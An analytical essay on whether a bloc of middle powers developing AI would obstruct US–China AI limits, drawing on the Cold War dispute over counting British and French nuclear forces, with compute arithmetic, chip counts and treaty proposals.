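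Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). He also said that the three leaders had not agreed to meet regularly in this format (Expert, *Владимир Путин выступил на пресс-конференции по итогам трехстороннего саммита в Китае*). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with Washington alone or with China as well (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

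There was a slight sign that China might be shifting its position. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the condition that the largest arsenals must shrink first, though he may have left it out only because the speech was short. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when the Chinese were asked to stop building, they asked in return whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Giving up 2,000 of its estimated 3,708 weapons would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China. Trump said this was hard for him to do, and after the summit he told Reuters the difficulty was partly psychological.

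Russia could sign the declaration without mentioning Britain and France because the declaration committed no one to reductions and so required no count of forces. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all issued the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022. They also have a standing forum, the P5 process, which Kimball says has met since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

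ECFR suggests that Britain and France could join some modest measures, and that this might make it easier for China to accept them:

- **Notice of missile launches.** Russia already exchanges warnings with the United States and with China. Britain and France give notice voluntarily under an international code of conduct.
- **Crisis centres.** The American and Russian centres work around the clock, and Washington used them on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that its alert was not directed at Russia. China, Britain and France could set up their own.
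- **A limit on missiles and bombers ready for use.** ECFR proposes New START's figure of 700 for the United States, Russia and China, as a voluntary commitment, and thinks Britain and France could accept it too. It warns that the limit could become unstable without formal verification.

The first two would be only a small burden on Britain and France. The third would not restrict them either, since each has only four missile submarines with 16 launch tubes per submarine, and France also has some aircraft. It also would not address Russia's complaint, because a limit of 700 for each country would allow the three Western powers 2,100 between them, while Meshkov wants a single Western total. Including Britain and France in an agreement therefore would not guarantee what Moscow used to call equal security.

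Kimball would go further by having all five states freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers, while Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START. In 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked Britain, France and China for a freeze. A freeze now would stop the increases that London and Paris have announced, along with China's much larger expansion, so of all these ideas it comes closest to offering both Moscow and Washington something they have asked for.

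### Whether Moscow wants a treaty

Zubenko's view is that Moscow used the issue as leverage. A blunter version is that Russia raises it when it doesn't want an agreement, and the record fits that fairly well. Moscow set the demand aside in 1974, 1987 and 1991, when it wanted the agreement on offer. It also accepted New START in 2010 and the treaty's extension in 2021 without having British and French forces counted. It raised the demand in 2013 while rejecting a proposal.

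Russian officials tend to attach other conditions to the demand. In 2013 it was one of several objections. After Shenzhen, Ryabkov said that nobody could consider nuclear risks apart from all the factors that affect strategic stability, including new military technologies, and he called this an irrevocable part of Russia's position. Even if Washington agreed to count every French warhead, Moscow would still have many other reasons to refuse.

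But dropping the demand does not prove that it was a pretext, and Russia has not behaved as if it wanted no limits at all. It offered to keep New START's ceilings after the treaty expired. On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, Peskov said that arms control needed urgent discussion, according to Life.ru's *Песков призвал срочно обсудить с США контроль над вооружениями*. Russia gave up nothing by calling for urgent discussion, and it gave up fairly little by offering to keep the ceilings, because inspections had already stopped. Still, the ceilings would have held the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads when it had many more in storage, which Russia had good reason to want.

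Moscow seems to want to keep the limits roughly where they were. Zubenko describes a Russian belief that further cuts would weaken Russia's deterrent unless all three Western nuclear powers took part. If so, the British and French share matters only above some threshold. Russia tolerated 30 per cent in 2010 but resisted 44 per cent in 2013. However, two cases are weak evidence, and a government that opposed lower ceilings for another reason, such as American missile defences, would have behaved the same way.

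The share can't explain the statements of early 2026, when Washington had not proposed a lower ceiling. Those statements look more like a reply to the American demand that China join the talks. Gatilov made British and French participation a condition for joining the wider talks that Washington wanted. Moscow's renewed interest after 2018 also coincided with the first Trump administration's failed attempt to bring China into three-way talks. Washington's insistence on including China, which refuses to take part, lets Moscow insist on Britain and France in the same way. But this doesn't explain Moscow's demand in 2013, when Obama was proposing cuts by Russia and the United States alone.

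The war in Ukraine has given Russia a motive it lacked in 1987, when the Politburo saw no danger of war with Britain or France. In 2022 France raised the alert level of its missile submarines, and Russia later lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons, which Zubenko links to the long-range missiles that Britain and France had supplied to Ukraine. In June 2026 Ryabkov accused both countries of behaving destructively as nuclear powers and threatening the security of all Europe (RT's *Рябков* (2026)). Officials have good reason to exaggerate such fears in public, but if Russian leaders do think they might one day fight Britain and France but not the United States, they will worry about British and French missiles whatever ceiling Washington accepts.

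## What a US–China AI limit would count, and what other countries have

Soviet negotiators could argue that British submarines should count because their treaties with Washington set ceilings on nuclear forces. The United States and China have no ceiling for AI, and by early December 2026 neither government had publicly proposed one. They had agreed to talk about the technology, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in military decisions.

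### The talks so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

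On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The day before the announcement, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

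Under the agenda Bessent described on 10 November, the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he had not said whether the incident channel was working.

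Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

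The military agreement is the closest the two governments have come to a limit, but it restricts how they use AI, not what they build. Either could train models of any size without breaking it. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

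The United States limits China's computing power on its own, through export controls. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies may buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In September, Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests, so Beijing would probably want to discuss them in any negotiation on AI limits.

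### What a limit could count

Cold War negotiators chose to count launchers largely because satellites could see them. AI has no equally convenient unit. An agreement could limit the computing power used to train one model, the number of advanced chips a country has, or the capabilities a model shows in tests. It could also ban some kinds of training or research.

Developers create a model in a *training run*, in which computers process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

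*C* = *n* × *p* × *u* × *t*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *p* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the fraction of that speed they reach, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act already uses this unit, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

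To measure *C*, inspectors would need the data centre's records or meters on the chips, and would have to check that the developer hadn't split one large run into several small ones. A fixed ceiling would also weaken over time, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which both came fairly close to the performance of the leading models while spending less. Developers can also use *distillation*, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one.

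Chips are easier to count than operations. They come from a small number of factories, and large data centres are conspicuous and use a lot of electricity. Analysts convert different types of chip into *H100 equivalents*, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half. Deciding which country the chips belong to is harder. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in France from an American owner, a treaty could count the chips as Chinese, French or American.

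A limit on chips would also restrict ordinary use of AI. Abecassis and colleagues point out that running a model takes more computing power as the number of users rises, but training it does not. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could reasonably argue that equal numbers of chips would leave it with far less AI per person. Washington could answer that a government can use the same chips for training.

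Tests are a more direct measure of what people are worried about. For example, an agreement might forbid companies to release any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, however little computing power was used to train it. But testers can miss abilities that they don't know how to bring out, and a developer might hide some. The model also has to exist before anyone can test it. Each government would have to let foreigners examine its country's best models or trust the results it was given. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a modest first step towards this kind of limit, though comparing methods is much easier than agreeing on a score that no model may exceed.

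A ban would not need a ceiling, but it would have to define what is banned. One candidate for a ban is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so negotiators would have to decide how much help to allow, and inspectors would have to examine researchers' work as well as their machines.

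### Draft agreements and their treatment of other countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superhuman AI as a possible cause of human extinction, has published a draft agreement that combines several of these limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict the scale of training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

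The United States and China would lead a coalition under this draft. Other countries could join with obligations of their own, so their chips wouldn't have to count toward an American or Chinese total. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a cap on computing power. It borrows from two treaties that differ greatly in how they treat countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and barred other members from acquiring any. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries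 that stay out.

The effect of an AI treaty on Britain or Japan would depend heavily on whether it followed the nuclear or the chemical pattern. On the nuclear pattern, the leading AI states could keep systems that everyone else had to forgo. On the chemical pattern, all members would have the same cap, and they might refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that had not joined.

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, suggested starting smaller when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Governments would first make agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

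All these plans would include other countries, whereas SALT bound only the two superpowers. Trump's guardrails for "the two of us" sound more like SALT, but he has not said what they would cover.

### Computing power outside the two leaders

*Middle powers* are countries such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have advanced economies but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI supercomputers, Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. That leaves about 5 per cent for all other countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. A bloc of every country except the United States and China would have about two-thirds of China's capacity and less than a seventh of America's.

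The memo also gives numbers of H100 equivalents for October 2025. The last column of the table shows how long each group would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations using all its chips at 40 per cent of full speed.

| | H100 equivalents | Share of the American figure | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 100% | 3 |
| China | 231,000 | 21% | 13 |
| G7 without the United States | 79,000 | 7% | 37 |

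No country could do this in practice, because the chips are in many places and already in use. But the calculation shows that the six G7 countries other than the United States (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had enough chips between them for a large training run, but not enough to do many such runs, try out new methods and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time. South Korea is not in the G7, so its chips would add to this total.

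Counting by owner gives a somewhat different result. Five American cloud companies control about 70 per cent of global AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Some of their data centres are in Europe and Asia, but a bloc could not depend on those if it fell out with Washington. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want a partnership to use as little foreign-owned computing as possible. Trump may also reduce the amount available, since he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

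European governments plan to add a good deal of computing power of their own. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the EU wants five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, according to an article on the OECD's AI website. Even if those chips were only as fast as an H100, the gigafactories would have more than six times the G7 total in the table.

The United States and China will keep expanding their AI capacity in the meantime. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 capital spending of five American technology companies at over $700 billion, much of it for AI. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing. Abecassis and colleagues cite a projection that a single leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, which is roughly the EU's entire commitment.

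### Their models

No middle power has a model as good as the best American ones. Mistral is the usual European example, and even Abecassis and colleagues, who want to encourage European efforts, say its models perform below the frontier. Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, writes of "years of failure to even get close to the frontier".

Middle powers can also use *open models*, which anyone can download and run. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these trail the leading closed models by more than six months, though they also estimate that some are only three months behind in certain abilities. But many of the open models they have in mind are American or Chinese. A country that downloads one gets a capable system without learning how to build the next, and the US or Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing more if it were worried about security.

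Ownership complicates this count too. Google DeepMind is based in London and employs many of Britain's best AI researchers, but it belongs to an American company. Britain would look much stronger if a treaty assigned models to countries by where the researchers worked rather than by who owned the company.

### Lithography machines and memory chips

Some middle powers matter more as suppliers than as developers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. The American company Micron makes most of the rest.

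None of this would show up in a count of training runs, chips or models, but their exports give the Netherlands and South Korea some influence over how fast other countries' stocks of chips can grow. A halt in Korean memory exports would hurt chipmakers within months, while a halt in Dutch machine exports would take longer to have an effect because factories could keep using the machines they had.

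Washington has strong leverage over both the Netherlands and South Korea, however. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and Nvidia is a major buyer of Korean memory. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew a licence to export one of these machines to China. The United States later used its own export rules to restrict sales of Korean memory to China. So far, these supplies have mostly helped the United States restrain China. Using them to bargain with Washington would be much riskier, particularly for South Korea, which relies on American troops for its defence.

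### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips that the United States and its allies use. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them, using ASML's machines. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan. A war over the island could therefore slow the growth of everyone's computing power more than any treaty would.

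Taiwan's factories would be a good place to verify a limit on chips, since inspectors could record each one before it was sold. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a separate state. Negotiators could perhaps avoid this problem by having TSMC or its customers report sales, without making Taiwan a party to the treaty.

Such reports would not cover chips that Chinese companies make at home. Trump acknowledged in November that if the United States stopped selling to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the reports would leave out few chips at first, but an agreement meant to last ten years would also need inspectors in Chinese factories.

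### Proposals to pool resources

No bloc of middle powers is building frontier AI, and no group of governments has set up a joint programme to do so. Some companies have begun to combine across borders. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is expanding into Europe, where it has made a deal with Aleph Alpha of Germany (Goldman 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, but no large Western democracy belongs to it.

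The *Blueprint* is the most detailed plan for countries to build frontier systems together. It argues that they can share the cost of training, which doesn't rise with the number of users, and each have a model that none could afford alone. The leading training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and staying at the frontier would also require many experiments. The plan is for members to concentrate on a general-purpose model and look for cheaper methods rather than match American spending.

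Its argument about people is less convincing than it first appears. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for California years ago. A partnership would have to persuade them to come back, which Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries, enough computing power and an inspiring purpose could do.

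They also see frontier models as a source of bargaining power, calling them "valuable cards" for future negotiations over AI. Taipei Times (2025) carried a similar appeal for middle powers to develop AI jointly, as European governments pooled money in the 1970s to build Airbus airliners. Airbus is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year, while an airliner can sell for decades.

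Other proposals avoid the race at the frontier. Brookings wants middle powers to cooperate on AI for critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than price. It says these countries are already late and cannot match American or Chinese spending. The aim is to keep some choice between American and Chinese suppliers. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests a smaller version for Britain and Canada. Neither plan would produce a model that American or Chinese negotiators had to worry about, though both might make their members harder to pressure.

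Britain has also begun an effort aimed at safeguards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts their summit in November 2027. He listed four aims, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*:

- People should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
- Developers should disclose risks and report incidents.
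- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public.

Burnham has not proposed a ceiling on chips or training. Britain can mainly offer expertise, since its AI Security Institute already evaluates models and was preparing technical standards for other governments to discuss. That expertise would be useful for a limit based on tests, even though Britain has little computing power of its own.

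A successful compact would be a huge victory for the middle powers, according to one person familiar with the plan cited in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. But Burnham will need both American and Chinese approval for the compact. Trump, who hands him the G20 presidency in December, has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

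## Would a middle-power AI bloc obstruct US–China limits?

Suppose that China one day copied the Soviet complaint about British and French missiles. Its argument would go roughly like this:

1. The United States and China agree on a ceiling for something both can count, such as the computing power used to train one model.
2. A bloc of middle powers outside the agreement builds systems of the kind the ceiling covers.
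3. China sees those systems as an addition to America's.
4. The bloc's systems grow large compared with the ceiling.
5. China refuses the limit, or leaves it, unless the agreement counts the bloc's systems or makes up for them.

Several researchers have asked how countries outside an AI agreement might affect it. The comparison with the Soviet demand is an inference, as are the predictions here about how Beijing or Washington would react.

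Cold War history supports the fifth step only weakly, because Moscow signed every treaty from SALT I to New START without getting British and French forces counted. The first step hasn't happened, since the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen sets no ceiling on AI. The objection would arise only if the two governments went on to limit chips, training or capabilities.

As for the second step, Britain already had missile submarines at sea when SALT opened, but no middle power has a frontier model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) even defines a middle power as a place where no developer had trained one by 30 July 2026. Leicht estimates that a bloc would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop a frontier model. Even if each chip counted as only one of the older H100s, that would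 be 38 times what the G7 countries other than the United States had in October 2025. He thinks the bloc might deploy a frontier model two years after starting if things went well.

Leicht doesn't expect governments to pay for this. An essay from Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks very hard. So for now Beijing would be objecting to a plan, unlike Moscow, which objected to missiles that Britain and France already had.

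### Who would play Moscow's part

China's case for counting the bloc's AI systems with America's would depend on how closely the bloc worked with Washington. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership, partly to give the United States and its allies a clear lead over their rivals. The partnership could eventually absorb private and national projects, and chipmakers could sell it their most advanced chips first. China would have good reason to count such a partnership's systems with America's, and a better case than the Soviet Union had for counting the missiles of France, which kept them out of NATO's plans.

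Beijing could also quote American officials, much as Soviet writers quoted British ministers on NATO. Washington leads Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains, while China has its own World AI Cooperation Organisation. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the State Department has said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" if they take a substantial part in rival initiatives. A Chinese negotiator could argue that a country that has had to choose Washington's side belongs in Washington's total. Kazakhstan would be harder to assign, since it joined both groups within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Washington could make the same complaint about members of China's organisation, such as Russia, if they built advanced models.

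A bloc that built models to stop depending on the United States would be different. Leicht thinks the likeliest founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely on American security guarantees, and he expects Washington to put pressure on any that did. American officials have already cut off allies once. In June 2026 they ordered Anthropic to end all foreign access to its best models, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government later lifted the restriction.

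Washington would therefore have its own reasons to object to an independent bloc. British missiles never threatened the United States, but a bloc's model could leak to China, help criminals attack American networks or take customers from American companies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power which expects AI to decide wars will guard its best systems from third parties. Such a power would presumably also dislike third parties building their own.

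A little algebra separates the two cases. Let *a* be the American total, *c* the Chinese total and *b* the bloc's. Let *α* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that Beijing gives to the chance that the bloc will act with Washington, and *β* the weight that Washington gives to the chance that the bloc will act against it. If each government wants at least to match what it might face, then

*c* ≥ *a* + *αb* and *a* ≥ *c* + *βb*.

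Adding these gives 0 ≥ (*α* + *β*)*b*, so no pair of ceilings can satisfy both governments unless the bloc has nothing or neither government fears it. With a loyal ally, *α* is close to 1 and *β* is close to 0, so Washington wants equal ceilings and Beijing wants its own to be about *b* higher. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same dispute over British and French forces in the 1970s.

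With an independent bloc, both weights are positive, and each government wants a margin over the other. Extra allowances can't give both of them one, but a smaller *b* would ease both governments' fears. In the Cold War, only Moscow wanted fewer British and French weapons, while Washington was selling missiles to Britain. An independent AI bloc might instead give the United States and China a common interest in holding it back. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev briefly discussed a similar idea at Reykjavik, that of jointly telling other countries to disarm.

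AI systems are also harder to add up than warheads. Two equal arsenals can hit twice as many targets as one, but two separately trained models don't combine into one model with twice the training. If a treaty limited the size of each training run, a bloc that stayed well below the limit would add little to what American developers could already do. Adding the bloc's chips to America's would make more sense, because more chips can run more copies of a model, whoever owns them.

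### How quickly a bloc could reach the ceiling

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that the United States and China each freeze the computing power of their largest training run at *L*, and that the bloc's largest run stands at 5 per cent of *L*. If the bloc multiplies the size of its largest run by *g* every year, starting from a share *s*, it reaches the ceiling after

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

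years. At fivefold growth, that is ln 20 / ln 5, or about 1.9 years. The table varies both assumptions.

| Starting share of *L* | Doubling each year | Tripling each year | Fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

The growth rate makes a big difference to when a bloc reaches the ceiling. At fivefold growth a year, a bloc that starts with 1 per cent gets there only a year later than one that starts with 5 per cent. Slowing a bloc that starts with 5 per cent from fivefold growth to doubling delays it by almost two and a half years.

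Between the early 1980s and the 1990s, Britain planned to go from about 128 submarine warheads to 512. Even if that had taken only ten years, it would have meant growth of 15 per cent a year. A bloc growing at that rate from 5 per cent would need nearly 22 years to reach *L*. When the superpowers signed the five-year Interim Agreement in 1972, they could assume that allied fleets would change little before it expired. If the United States and China signed a five-year AI agreement, they could not assume the same about a bloc that started at 5 per cent, in any column of the table.

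The freeze itself is part of the reason. If American and Chinese developers were also multiplying their training runs by five every year, a bloc doing the same would stay at 5 per cent indefinitely. A freeze would let the bloc catch up, which could make its project look more worthwhile. Leicht made a similar point about China on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that a slowdown covering only frontier development would hurt the United States most, because China could use the time to improve its chipmaking and spread AI through its economy.

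However, fivefold growth can't last long. At that rate the bloc would reach 156 times *L* after five years, but it would run short of money, electricity or chips well before then. The first column of the table might better describe a bloc that had to buy its chips from American companies.

Better training methods would help the bloc even if it got no new chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a bloc with 5 per cent of *L* and no growth in hardware could, after 2.7 years, train a model as capable as one that a run of size *L* could have produced on the day of signing. If the bloc's training runs also grew fivefold each year, it would need only 1.1 years.

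American and Chinese developers would presumably learn the better methods too, so the bloc wouldn't overtake them that way. That would reassure a government worried about being outnumbered, but not one that had signed the treaty to prevent some dangerous ability from existing anywhere, which is the kind of limit Barnett has in mind.

A bloc that passed 100 per cent of *L* could build the largest model in the world, because the US and China would have promised not to exceed *L*. Britain and France would have gained no such lead by passing 100 per cent in the INF talks. In October 1983 Yuri Andropov offered to keep about 140 SS-20s in Europe, fewer than the 162 British and French missiles, but Britain and France remained far behind both superpowers in total firepower.

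### What makes AI unlike missiles

A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Moscow had years to watch Britain receive Polaris, but under an AI treaty Beijing would have to worry that Washington might give an ally its best model in an afternoon. Beijing and Washington would both have to worry that the bloc might publish a model or lose one to thieves. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a bloc releasing open models four months behind the frontier would put the Americans "on a clock", because every terrorist and hostile state would get each dangerous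 ability four months after the frontier models had it.

The ease of copying AI models also gives the bloc a reason to accept limits. The United States and China could offer it a finished model that complied with the treaty, at almost no cost to themselves, and members might then see less need to train their own. By contrast, the United States had to supply Britain with missiles and maintain them for decades to keep it a nuclear power.

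Companies can also put chips in other countries. An American developer could get around a ceiling on domestic chips by training its next model in Norway or Canada, so the treaty would need a rule against circumvention like Article XII of SALT II, and the parties would probably quarrel over it often. But a data centre abroad has a host government that can admit inspectors and an owner who can switch the machines off. The agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require members to gather their chips in monitored centres, partly so that outsiders couldn't rent them for forbidden work. A middle power that hosts many such chips could help a limit work by letting inspectors in.

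AI capability is much harder to count than missiles. In 1983 the number of SS-20s that matched the British and French warheads varied by more than 100 depending on what each Polaris missile was assumed to carry, but negotiators could at least agree on what a warhead was. An AI model may do badly on one test and well on another, and its developer may improve it without new training by letting it work longer on each problem. A government that wanted to reject a limit could always find a test on which the bloc looked dangerous, and a government that wanted an agreement could choose one on which it looked less so.

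**Researchers can also move.** MIRI warns that few researchers can advance frontier AI, and that if even a small number of them moved to a country outside the agreement, they would help its programme disproportionately. Leicht's project would depend on hiring former employees of American laboratories, and he puts its total personnel bill at $65 billion. A US–China halt would leave many of those employees with little to do, and the bloc could probably hire them for less. This may be the difference that most clearly encourages obstruction, because the treaty would free up the staff the bloc had found hardest to get.

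Some likely members of the bloc, however, make things that a limit on chips would depend on, whereas Britain and France supplied nothing that SALT needed. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants, alongside the United States and China, because of their place in the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could help enforce a limit or refuse to, even without AI models of their own.

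How members would use these supplies depends partly on what they were trying to protect. Leicht imagines a "coercion shield" for the bloc's laboratory. If Washington blocked chip sales to it, members would withhold lithography machines and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, would use the same supplies to bargain for access to American models, without building a laboratory. Leicht's plan would commit the bloc's main source of influence to protecting a frontier project, possibly against a treaty meant to stop it. Under guywj's plan, members could still offer to cooperate with a treaty in exchange for access.

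Finally, no leader of a ten-country coalition could speak for it the way François Mitterrand could for France when he said that French deterrence was himself. Both Leicht and guywj expect the United States to try to draw members away one at a time. Leicht wonders whether Britain could refuse an offer of American data centres and an exemption from export controls. A bloc that breaks up easily would be less of an obstacle to a treaty than the French navy was, but its promises would also be less reliable.

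### Trying the Cold War devices on AI

The SALT ceilings were high enough for Soviet leaders to tolerate the British and French missiles. A limit on chips could work the same way for a while. If the ceiling were the 1,079,000 H100 equivalents that the United States had in October 2025, China, which had 231,000, could add 848,000. That is more than ten times what the other six G7 countries had between them, so Beijing wouldn't need to mention those countries. But China could use this room only if it could make or buy the chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

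Headroom helps much less with a limit on training. If the parties chose *L* because larger models seemed dangerous, they could not tacitly allow either side to exceed it. Even if Washington let China go 20 per cent over, a bloc that started at 5 per cent of *L* and grew fivefold each year would use up that margin in about ten months.

**A right to respond.** In 1972, Vladimir Semenov claimed a right to build more Soviet submarines if the allies built more. That right was practical because satellites could spot a new submarine years before it went to sea. A 90-day AI training run, however, might end before China had proof that it had begun. MIRI's draft would let a technical body change the limit on training immediately when delay was dangerous, unless the governing council objected. That solves the problem of speed, but raising the limit so that the parties could keep up would restart the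 race, while lowering it would make them give up more because of a country that had given up nothing.

In 1985 Gorbachev offered Britain and France separate talks. A middle-power bloc might be more willing to accept such an offer than Margaret Thatcher was, since many of its likely members have asked for rules on frontier AI. But its members would have trouble agreeing on a position. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* describes how France pressed the EU in September to lift sanctions on one Russian, after which Luxembourg demanded the same for another. The United States might treat talks between its allies and Beijing as disloyalty, judging by the State Department's statement about Pax Silica. The talks would also have to be quick. SALT II took more than six and a half years, and even the slowest bloc in the table could reach the ceiling in about that time.

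**A complete ban on one class of missile** removed the need to count British and French missiles in 1987. Leicht thinks a ban on superintelligence would be too vague, because a developer could claim to comply by keeping its system worse than people at a trivial task such as colouring in. He is more sympathetic to banning closed loops of recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would be the same for both parties, leaving nothing to compensate for.

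But a ban on recursive self-improvement would also be the hardest limit to sustain if anyone stayed outside it. Gorbachev could give up all his SS-20s while Britain and France kept their missiles, because he still had thousands of strategic warheads to deter them. If recursive self-improvement gave its owner the decisive advantage that some people expect, the United States and China would have nothing left to offset the bloc having it alone. If it turned out less powerful, they could tolerate an outsider, but they would also have less need for a ban.

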